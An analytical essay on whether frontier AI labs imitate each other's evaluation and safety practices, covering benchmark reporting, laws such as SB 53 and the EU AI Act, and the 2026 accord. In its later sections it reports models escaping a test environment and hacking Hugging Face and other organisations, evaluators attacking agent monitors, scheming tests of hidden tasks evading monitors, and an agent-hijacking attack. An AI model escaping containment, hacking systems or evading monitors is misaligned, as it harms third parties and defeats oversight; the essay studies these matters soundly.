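*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares models at a single date. The paper is about Indian AI, but Agarwal and Jain also collected published scores in August 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Their tables show only the best score on each test, though they sometimes mention in the text who else reported one. That is enough to compare the labs on cybersecurity and on harder programming tasks.

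OpenAI reported all four of the cybersecurity benchmarks examined, and Anthropic reported at least one, ExploitBench, so the overlap between these two American labs was at least 25%. Neither Moonshot nor Alibaba reported any, so the overlap between either Chinese lab and either American lab was zero.

In programming, by contrast, the American–Chinese pair (Anthropic and Alibaba) overlaps at least as much as the American pair (Anthropic and OpenAI). Agarwal and Jain list OpenAI scores on all four of the harder tests but an Anthropic score only on SWE-bench Pro, so the American pair's overlap is again 1/4. Alibaba also reported SWE-bench Pro. Its overlap with Anthropic is between 1/4, if it reported all of the other three tests, and 1/1, if it reported none of them.

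I don't put much weight on the exact programming figures. Agarwal and Jain give GPT-5.6 Sol the same score, 73.0, on both SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, which may be a copying error. If so, the American pair could have shared none of the four tests. Agarwal and Jain also write that Anthropic doesn't publish scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but CodingFleet's copy of the June table includes a score for Fable 5. Counting it would raise the American pair's overlap to two of the four.

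The American and Chinese labs reported at least one programming test in common, and such tests help sell a model to software developers anywhere. Only the two American labs reported cybersecurity tests. If evaluation practices spread through contact, we would expect this pattern, because the American labs have more contact with each other than with the Chinese labs. But both American labs have also published safety frameworks that cover cyberattacks, and their customers and governments may be asking for the results, which could also explain the pattern.

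### Using a rival's own test

The best evidence of imitation comes from benchmarks that one lab created and its rivals then reported. OpenAI released BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, in 2025. By August 2026, the developers of three of the four leading models in Agarwal and Jain's survey had published scores on it, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the highest, 91.2. Sarvam AI, an Indian developer, had also published scores on it.

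OpenAI also created GDPval, a set of tasks from professional work. Anthropic's June table included a version of it, GDPval-AA, on which Fable 5 scored 1,932 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,769.

Moonshot and Sarvam did not need contact with OpenAI to use BrowseComp, because it was public. But they might have chosen the test regardless of who made it, as xAI might have done with Anthropic's sycophancy method.

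Outside rankings may also lead labs to converge on the same benchmarks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that both Anthropic and Google cite the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent score that combines several tests. Any lab that wants to rank well on the index has a reason to run the tests in it, even if it ignores the benchmarks its rivals report.

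### Reasons not to copy

Agarwal and Jain found that even the leading developers do not report a common set of benchmarks, and tend to publish the tests that highlight their own models' strengths. If labs simply copied each other's benchmarks, they would have a common set by now.

Anthropic's June table fits this. In the ten rows that CodingFleet copied, Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wherever they had a score. It led Gemini by 0.2 points on GPQA Diamond, and scored 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond against 5.7% for GPT-5.5. We would also see these results if Fable 5 were simply the best model at the time.

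Labs can also make their models look better by choosing how a shared test is run. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, got that result with software that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. With the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models from different labs, Astra scored 62.7%.

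Rivalry can push a lab either to report a rival's benchmark or to leave it out. Leaving out a popular test may make the lab look as if it has something to hide, but publishing a poor score gives evidence that its rival is better. We should expect labs to copy a rival's benchmark mostly when they can do well on it, or when so many customers expect a score that omitting it would look worse than a poor result.

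Some results suggest that labs do feel pressure to report. Anthropic's November table included AutomationBench, a test of business tasks on which Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%. Sarvam published a BrowseComp score of 49.5, just over half of Kimi K3's. It's hard to see what either company gained from publishing these figures except credibility, though Sarvam may have wanted to measure its progress, and Anthropic could still show that it was ahead of OpenAI.

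In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) collected the scores of 34 models from ten labs on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. He then used each model's programming score to predict its science score. On average, Anthropic's models scored 6.9 points lower on science than predicted, while Google's scored 5.5 points higher. Both scores were publicly available for all 34 models, mostly from the labs themselves, even though a lab that cared only about flattering itself would have left out the test that suited it less.

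### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

The history of SWE-bench Verified is unusually easy to follow, because OpenAI publicly introduced it, abandoned it and recommended a replacement. Academic researchers created the original SWE-bench, which runs tests on the code a model writes to fix a reported problem in a real open-source project. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 of its tasks that human programmers had checked.

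| OpenAI's step | What other labs did |
|---|---|
| Publishes SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 | Anthropic reports it in October 2024 and DeepSeek in December; scores exist for ten labs by March 2026 |
| Stops using it, February 2026 | At least two of the five labs in Wang and colleagues' audit probably still cite it in March and April |
| Recommends SWE-bench Pro, February 2026 | Anthropic reports it by June and Alibaba by August |
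| Retracts the recommendation, July 2026 | Press accounts of Anthropic's November results cite FrontierSWE v2 instead |

Labs adopted SWE-bench Verified quickly and widely. Five of the ten labs in Amin's data are Chinese. Anthropic was in close contact with OpenAI through former colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum. DeepSeek wasn't, yet it adopted the benchmark only about two months after Anthropic. If contact had made much difference, we would expect a longer gap between the well-connected labs and the rest. But two dates are weak evidence, and they depend on when each company had a model to release.

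Labs were much slower to follow OpenAI in giving up SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measured programming ability well. Some models had seen the problems in training, and many of the tasks were faulty. Two months later, labs were still publishing scores on it. Amin checked his predictions using five models released in April 2026, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and the check required a SWE-bench Verified score for each.

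Rivals also had good reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified. By March 2026 the five best models in Amin's data were within 1.3 points of each other on the test, so scores on it barely distinguished them. Their scores on GPQA Diamond spanned 9.1 points. Yet other labs didn't quickly follow when a leading lab publicly stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. They may have kept reporting it because customers recognised it, or to show progress over their own earlier models.

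Imitation is also harder to detect when labs drop the same test, because they may have had the same reason to drop it. In Agarwal and Jain's survey, none of the four leading models had a reported score on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Strong models now score close to the maximum on both, so each lab could easily have dropped them without noticing that others had. Sarvam still reported both, with 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500. It may have been following what the leaders used to publish, or it may have preferred tests on which it looked competitive.

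OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro seems to have fared better, at least for a while. In June 2026, less than four months after the recommendation, Anthropic prominently featured Fable 5's score of 80.3% on the test in its announcement, The Decoder reported. But SWE-bench Pro had been public since September 2025, and Wang and colleagues' rule implies that at least two of their five labs already cited it in spring 2026, though one may have been OpenAI. Labs that needed a harder programming test may have chosen it before OpenAI recommended it, or regardless of its advice.

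Wang and colleagues had an agent read the task descriptions and grading rules of both benchmarks. It flagged major flaws in 85 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement (11.6%), and in 21 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified (4.2%). This method misses many flaws. OpenAI had examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, roughly four times as many as the agent flagged. Even so, the comparison suggests that labs that switched to SWE-bench Pro may not have gained a more reliable measure.

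OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July. Agarwal and Jain's August survey still includes SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max, but the labs behind those models had little time to react. In November, accounts of Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2 led with FrontierSWE v2, on which the model scored 69.9%. Anthropic may have dropped SWE-bench Pro because OpenAI had retracted its recommendation, or because Anthropic's own models were approaching the maximum score. It may also still report the benchmark, since the published accounts cover only part of its results table.

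The evidence for imitation is strongest at the start, when rivals with very different ties quickly adopted SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had published. There is much less evidence that labs follow a leader's judgement of which tests are good. If they did, we would expect them to have stopped using SWE-bench Verified sooner.

### What makes a benchmark popular?

If labs don't choose benchmarks mainly for their quality, they may choose them for their creators' reputation, much as companies copy the choices of prominent firms. Nobody seems to have tested this for labs, but *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar for researchers.

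They studied 31 benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024 for three safety problems: jailbreaks, hallucination (when a model makes things up), and prompt injection (when someone hides instructions in material the model reads). They measured each benchmark's popularity by its citation density, the average number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations.

The researchers measured reputation by h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The highest h-index among a benchmark's authors correlated with its citation density at 0.71, which is strong for this kind of data. Having a contributor from industry made no detectable difference.

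Chu and colleagues also spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code, and only 39% of the benchmarks worked without changes. Papers with code that ran had a significantly higher citation density than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004), but papers whose code needed extra repairs did not.

This doesn't quite show that researchers prefer code that works. The significant difference was between benchmarks with working code and those with no accessible code, and only about three of the 31 benchmarks had code that the team couldn't run at all. The result might mean only that researchers use benchmarks they can get.

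Chu and colleagues found no significant correlation between a benchmark's citations and either automated measures of its code quality or how actively its authors maintained the code. But only 27 of the benchmarks had public repositories. With so few, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.4 to be statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons, so they could have missed a modest preference for good code.

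The correlation with the h-index also doesn't show that researchers were copying prominent people. Well-known researchers may get more attention for the same work, or they may make better benchmarks in ways that code-quality scores don't measure. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. The same problem arises with doctors and labs, where a hidden trait can look like influence.

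Citations are also only a proxy for use. A researcher can cite a benchmark to criticise it, and a lab can run one for years without citing it. Labs might care less than academics about whether a benchmark's code works, since their engineers can repair it, and about its authors' reputation, since their customers may never have heard of those authors. A study of labs would need to record who made each benchmark, how much work it took to run and which labs reported it, and it would need to include benchmarks that no lab used.

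## Are labs following one another or answering the same laws and incidents?

Labs choose their own benchmarks, but governments now require some of their other testing. A series of security incidents in 2026 also put the leading labs under the same public pressure. These shared pressures could make labs' practices more alike even if no lab paid attention to the others. How much of the similarity they explain depends on what the rules require and whether labs were already doing it.

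### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking them to find their weaknesses. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is a simple way to show compliance. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and to assess the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no more dangerous than one they know to be safe or they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

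Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models itself, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and checks capability thresholds, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only in-house. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The act doesn't prescribe any particular test.

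New York's RAISE Act requires a similar framework from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally gives them 15 days. The main duties in both states apply to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to the legal website Lawfare. An Illinois measure, SB 315, deals with audits.

On 17 February 2025, NVIDIA published the last of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared. The table shows how long after that date each rule began to apply.

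| Rule | Applies from | Main duty on evaluation | Time after NVIDIA's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 Aug 2025 | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial tests | 5½ months |
| California's SB 53 | 1 Jan 2026 | Published framework and summaries of risk assessments | 10½ months |
| European Commission's enforcement powers | 2 Aug 2026 | Cooperation with the Commission's requests and evaluations | 17½ months |
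| New York's RAISE Act | 1 Jan 2027 | Published framework and rapid incident reports | 22½ months |

All twelve companies had published a framework before any of these rules applied, though xAI's was still a draft. But they may have been preparing for the rules. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, days before OpenAI published its framework, and drafts of the Code were public when seven companies published their frameworks in February 2025. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 is the hardest to explain this way.

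Outside testing also came before the laws. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would arrange internal and external security tests before releasing models. A White House official said the promise would change some companies' practices, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. But ARC Evals had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic months earlier, and the promise applied mainly to future models, according to Tech Monitor's *White House secures AI safety commitment*. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' progress a year later for MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), thought it was unclear whether they would have taken the same measures without the promise.

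### What a law adds when most labs already comply

Once most labs have a practice, a law mainly makes it harder to give up. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer that breaks the act, including by failing to follow its framework, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Zhu found that labs have often loosened their commitments when revising their frameworks, so the duty to disclose and explain changes may matter more than the duty to publish a framework.

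A company can also respond by promising less, because the state can only hold it to what its framework contains. Microsoft may have done this when it moved to yearly reviews, citing legal requirements. California law and the EU Code both set a minimum of one review a year. If other labs also settle on the legal minimum, that will make their frameworks more alike.

A law can also reach companies that ignored earlier promises. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so by December 2025, but it has signed the EU Code. Signatories send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral could therefore have a framework that METR's count of published documents would miss.

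None of this explains why several labs use the same virology questions. The laws cover the reporting format and parts of the procedure, but mostly let companies choose which tests to use.

### Did the labs write the rules?

SB 53 requires much the same contents as the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by May 2024, including capability thresholds, safeguards and security for a model's weights. Governments helped write the Seoul commitments after those frameworks and before SB 53, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that legislators copied the labs.

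The wording of the two laws is better evidence of the labs' influence. The AI Act holds evaluations to the "state of the art", and under SB 53 developers must describe how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices". Both phrases make current practice part of the legal standard. If the leading labs all dropped a difficult test, a regulator would find it harder to argue that the law required it.

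Labs have also tried to shape the rules. The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the revenue threshold as a way to protect smaller companies, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that it spares them the burden. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May, partly to inform emerging standards.

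In June 2026 Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas, including biological weapons and loss of control, and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. The incidents of that summer had not yet become public, so Anthropic can't have got the idea of stronger outside testing from them.

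A law can spread one lab's practice to others, which makes it harder to treat laws as an alternative to imitation. Suppose Anthropic invents a practice, California writes it into law, and Meta complies. Meta would then have adopted Anthropic's practice without having any contact with Anthropic or feeling any need to keep up with it. A researcher who looked only at the adoption dates would see a common cause and might not notice that the practice had started in a lab.

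### Government testers

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day. Each agreement gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The shared date isn't evidence that either lab copied the other, because the same agency negotiated with both.

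Labs also learn from these institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. On their own, they seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. CAISI's staff then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Someone who has learned this at OpenAI can look for the same weakness at Anthropic without revealing where they first saw it. The UK institute has shared findings more directly, by passing its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its American counterpart.

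Governments can also pressure labs. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. According to the newsletter writer mattsbiodefense in *Five Things* (2026), the US government had Anthropic's Fable model switched off that same month, and Anthropic redeployed it on 1 July. He described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as still "(somewhat) behind bars" at the time. If his account is right, both labs had a strong reason to satisfy the government's testers that summer, regardless of what the other lab did.

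It would help to know which labs the institutes had tested, and when. If a new technique appeared only in labs that CAISI had worked with, and soon after that work, contact with CAISI would be the best explanation. If labs that CAISI had never tested tightened their evaluations soon after the Fable shutdown, they were more likely reacting to the threat of a similar shutdown.

### From the first incident to the accord

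On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google later acknowledged the incidents in tests run with Irregular.

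Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the labs often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The disclosures therefore clustered partly because the first one drew attention to the problem. SB 53 doesn't explain them well, because it requires reports to the state, not to the public. Its definition of a critical incident also centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a break-in that harms nobody physically.

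METR, an outside evaluator, published a proposal on 28 July for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents, and on 26 August it published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same that day. On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing incidents, under which it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

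Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its text. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and put a committee of its board in charge of oversight. They also promised that their models would "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is very likely a response to the summer's incidents.

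The accord was weaker than the pledges of 12 September. It didn't promise outsiders the same access as employees or the right to publish. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that it set no common testing method and appointed no common auditor. The accord did state that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

### What the companies have done since

The negotiations over access were difficult. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about what evaluators couldn't see.

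The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

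OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Size | Six METR staff | Apollo has six people for four months; Transluce has six weeks |
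| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Set separately for each assessment |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages it | OpenAI limits whom evaluators can talk to |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Checks on the company's own safety practices | Yes | No, according to thezvi |

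METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic described its other partnerships as early and more limited. Anthropic's first named evaluator, Accenture, also has a joint business group with the company, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab, Tom's Guide reports.

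OpenAI's terms still improved on some of its earlier ones. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026). Under the November agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Three safety researchers OpenAI had fired called the November agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, while two of them believe it was over how they communicated with outside evaluators. They knew the negotiations from the inside, but they are also in a dispute with the company.

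The other four signatories had less to show by early December, with the 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor still to come.

### Three explanations for the autumn

Different causes can lead several labs to adopt the same safety measure together. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to get developers to stop work on a dangerous model: public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a shared auditor, and a law. In each case, an outsider might see that several companies had paused without knowing why.

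Rivalry is the best explanation for Altman's pledge. He made it in response to Amodei's the same day, when customers and politicians were comparing the two companies. The July attack explains why both were thinking about outside scrutiny, but not why they made the same promise on the same day, 53 days later. Rivalry could also explain why OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise more closely than its practice, since anyone can notice that a company has no embedded evaluators, but few customers will check whether the evaluators can use its internal messaging system.

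Rivalry explains less of what the rest of the industry did. Google and Meta compete with both companies, yet the accord they signed 17 days later committed them to less. If they had been very worried about falling behind Anthropic, they might have offered employee-level access too.

The companies may also have coordinated in private. OpenAI and Anthropic had negotiated over testing each other's models earlier in the year, and in September they were planning a standards body with Google. They also wanted similar control over what evaluators published, but any company with trade secrets would want that. The terms they eventually announced differed a good deal, which makes a private agreement on a common version of embedded evaluation less likely. A secret agreement isn't needed to explain the accord, because the companies coordinated on it openly with help from the White House.

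OpenAI favors the explanation that every lab faces the same problem. California sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and what the attorney general said were dozens of other incidents. A spokesperson replied that the suit singled OpenAI out over a challenge that every major lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). As the defendant, OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, but the other labs' disclosures support it.

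The suit itself can't have prompted OpenAI's agreements with evaluators, even though both came on the same day, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts.

The incidents can't be the whole explanation either, because Anthropic had already been giving METR unusual access for about a year. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR (2025) read an unredacted version and interviewed key employees. In May 2026 METR (2026) said publicly that part of a later Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also taken part in a METR study of rogue AI agents in February and March, which led to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026).

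The idea of giving outsiders deep access was also public by then. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had proposed four levels of assurance for audits. They placed the best current practice at the first level and recommended that the leading companies soon move to the second, which involves more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word. Staff from three of the four evaluators that OpenAI later chose had co-written the paper.

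METR's work shows how a method can move between labs. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October it reported a very similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, this time with a researcher from Redwood Research. The incidents probably made OpenAI more willing to take part, but METR brought experience from Anthropic. I think the incidents and the political attention most likely determined when labs acted that autumn, while the evaluators supplied much of what they did. Rivalry best explains how quickly OpenAI made its first promise.

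### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Labs that a rule doesn't cover are the most useful for telling imitation from compliance. If a developer with less than $500 million in revenue publishes a framework like the one SB 53 requires, the act's main duties can't be the reason, unless the company expects to grow past the threshold. Magic, a small start-up, published its framework well before the act existed. Ideally, we would compare many labs just above the threshold with many just below it, but there are too few of either.

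Chinese labs are only a partial test of whether labs follow one another or respond to the same laws. The AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it excludes only Chinese labs that stay out of that market. Chinese labs also have links to other labs, however weak. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list more than 100 contributors to a report on AI safety research, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. If a Chinese lab that stays out of the EU adopted an evaluation practice, that would count against the law as an explanation but wouldn't rule out contact.

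The labs' internal practices are also hard to see from outside. Zhipu said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but preferred not to publish the plan because its models weren't that advanced yet.

Microsoft and Amazon are a better test for embedded evaluators. Both develop models and compete with the accord's signatories, but neither signed it. If they bring in evaluators with an employee's access, the accord can't have obliged them to. Stronger evidence of imitation would be if they also adopted details that no rule requires, such as Anthropic's three tiers or an evaluator's right to dispute redactions in public. But they might have got those details from METR, so we would also need to know whom they had hired.

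California's lawsuit could provide another test. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to make its testing safe, and the order would bind only OpenAI. If Anthropic and Google then adopted the same measures, they might be keeping up with a rival or trying to avoid being sued themselves. It would help to look at a company that competes with OpenAI for customers but faces no risk of a lawsuit in California.

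Internal documents would be more informative than any of these comparisons, and the lawsuit may reveal some. If OpenAI was already drafting plans for employee-level access in August, it was probably responding to the Hugging Face attack. If the first draft dates from after Amodei's announcement on 12 September, OpenAI was matching a rival. If the two companies had exchanged drafts before that day, they had arranged the matching pledges together.

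## Which practices have become standard, and how much of each was copied?

By June 2026, just over half of the leading developers published tests for the same few dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared the flagship models of nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The table below takes its figure for external testing from the institute's previous edition, which covered eight companies and came out on 2 December 2025, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The figure for full test conditions comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who examined three labs' reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

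| Practice | Labs shown to use it | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons | 5 of 9 | June 2026 |
| Tests for help with cyberattacks | 5 of 9 | June 2026 |
| Tests for scheming or deception | 5 of 9 | June 2026 |
| Tests of automated AI research | 4 of 9 | June 2026 |
| Published safety framework | 5 of 9 | June 2026 |
| External testing before release | 5 of 8 | December 2025 |
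| Some account of how testers drew out the model's abilities | 5 of 9 | June 2026 |
| A full account of those conditions | 0 of 3 | Spring 2025 |
| Human uplift trial on the current flagship model | 0 of 9 | June 2026 |

A human uplift trial compares people who use a model with people who don't, to measure how much the model increases their ability to cause harm.

These counts depend on what companies disclose. The institute relied largely on public documents, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A lab may run the tests without publishing any record of them, as DeepSeek reportedly does. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, but that matters more for its letter grades than for these counts.

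The same five companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the adopters in every row marked "5 of 9" in the table. There are 126 ways to choose five companies from nine, so if each practice had spread separately and at random, two practices would rarely have had the same five adopters. Labs probably adopted the practices together, because a lab that publishes a framework and a detailed system card meets the criteria for most of the rows at once. The table therefore provides much less evidence about diffusion than nine independent practices would.

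### Same danger, different tests

The Future of Life Institute also lists many of the tests each lab ran, so we can see whether labs use the same test for the same danger.

| Danger | Labs that test for it | Most widely shared test | Labs that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 5 | Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI |
| Cyberattacks | 5 | Cybench | Anthropic, Meta, xAI |
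| Automated AI research | 4 | MLE-Bench | OpenAI, Meta |
| Scheming or deception | 5 | None | None |

Labs share the most tests in biology, where SecureBio has supplied questions to several competing labs. Cybench is a public set of hacking challenges, so labs could adopt it without any contact. Meta has used MLE-Bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions that OpenAI created as a test, and other labs have used OpenAI's BrowseComp.

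Labs test different things under the heading of scheming. Anthropic checked whether Claude could complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Google DeepMind used its own challenges on stealth and situational awareness, and OpenAI relied partly on Apollo. xAI measured honesty and sycophancy, which is very different from testing whether a model would sabotage its developer's work. The labs may have got the idea of testing for scheming from one another, from Apollo or from published research, but they don't seem to have copied each other's tests. However, the institute's lists may omit a shared test.

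Even labs that use the same test often run it differently. xAI used only the VCT questions without images. Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tasks in the Research Engineering Benchmark, a test of AI research skills, because they required internet access. Meta reported Cybench results for anything from one attempt per challenge to 30. If a model solves a challenge one time in ten, its chance of success is 10% with one attempt, but with 30 attempts it is

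1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

A lab can also adopt a test without using it for the same purpose as other labs. Anthropic used CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, to assess the danger from Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai published a CyberGym score of 43.2% for GLM-5, but only as a measure of the model's ability.

### External tests and uplift trials

The five labs that reported external testing in late 2025 gave testers very different conditions. According to the previous edition from the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access any tester received was between two and three weeks at OpenAI, between three and five weeks at Google DeepMind, and more than five weeks at xAI.

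xAI also said that it had given testers a version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests, while Google DeepMind's testers got the ordinary model with its safety filters off. On these figures, xAI had one of the most generous arrangements. But it didn't name its testers, so nobody outside can ask them whether that was true.

The labs also tested at different stages. xAI and Z.ai said that outside tests had finished before broad internal use of the model began, whereas OpenAI's finished afterwards. Tests that finish later can't protect against harm from early internal use.

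Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access and little information or time. The EU Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Their paper, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposes three levels of access, from querying the model with minimal information about it to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information. Without some such scale, a lab can say it has adopted external testing while deciding for itself how much access to give.

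Human uplift trials have become less common at individual labs, although the EU Code lists them as an example of a suitable method. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with PhDs tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, but none for Opus 4.7. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI hasn't mentioned a randomised trial since its GPT-5 system card.

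Some of this work has moved to a shared project. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped pay for a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory work either with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with only the internet. Google DeepMind used the early results when it assessed a later Gemini model. Contact between labs may have reduced the number of separate trials, because several labs can use the results of one trial. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) concludes that uplift studies are still too few, and too inconsistent in method, to inform policy with confidence.

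### Adopting a practice for show

Sociologists have an explanation for practices that organisations share in name but not in substance. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that procedures can bring an organisation trust and resources even if they don't improve its work. If the procedures would interfere with that work, the organisation can keep them for show and carry on as before. This is called decoupling, and it may have happened with some ISO 9000 certificates.

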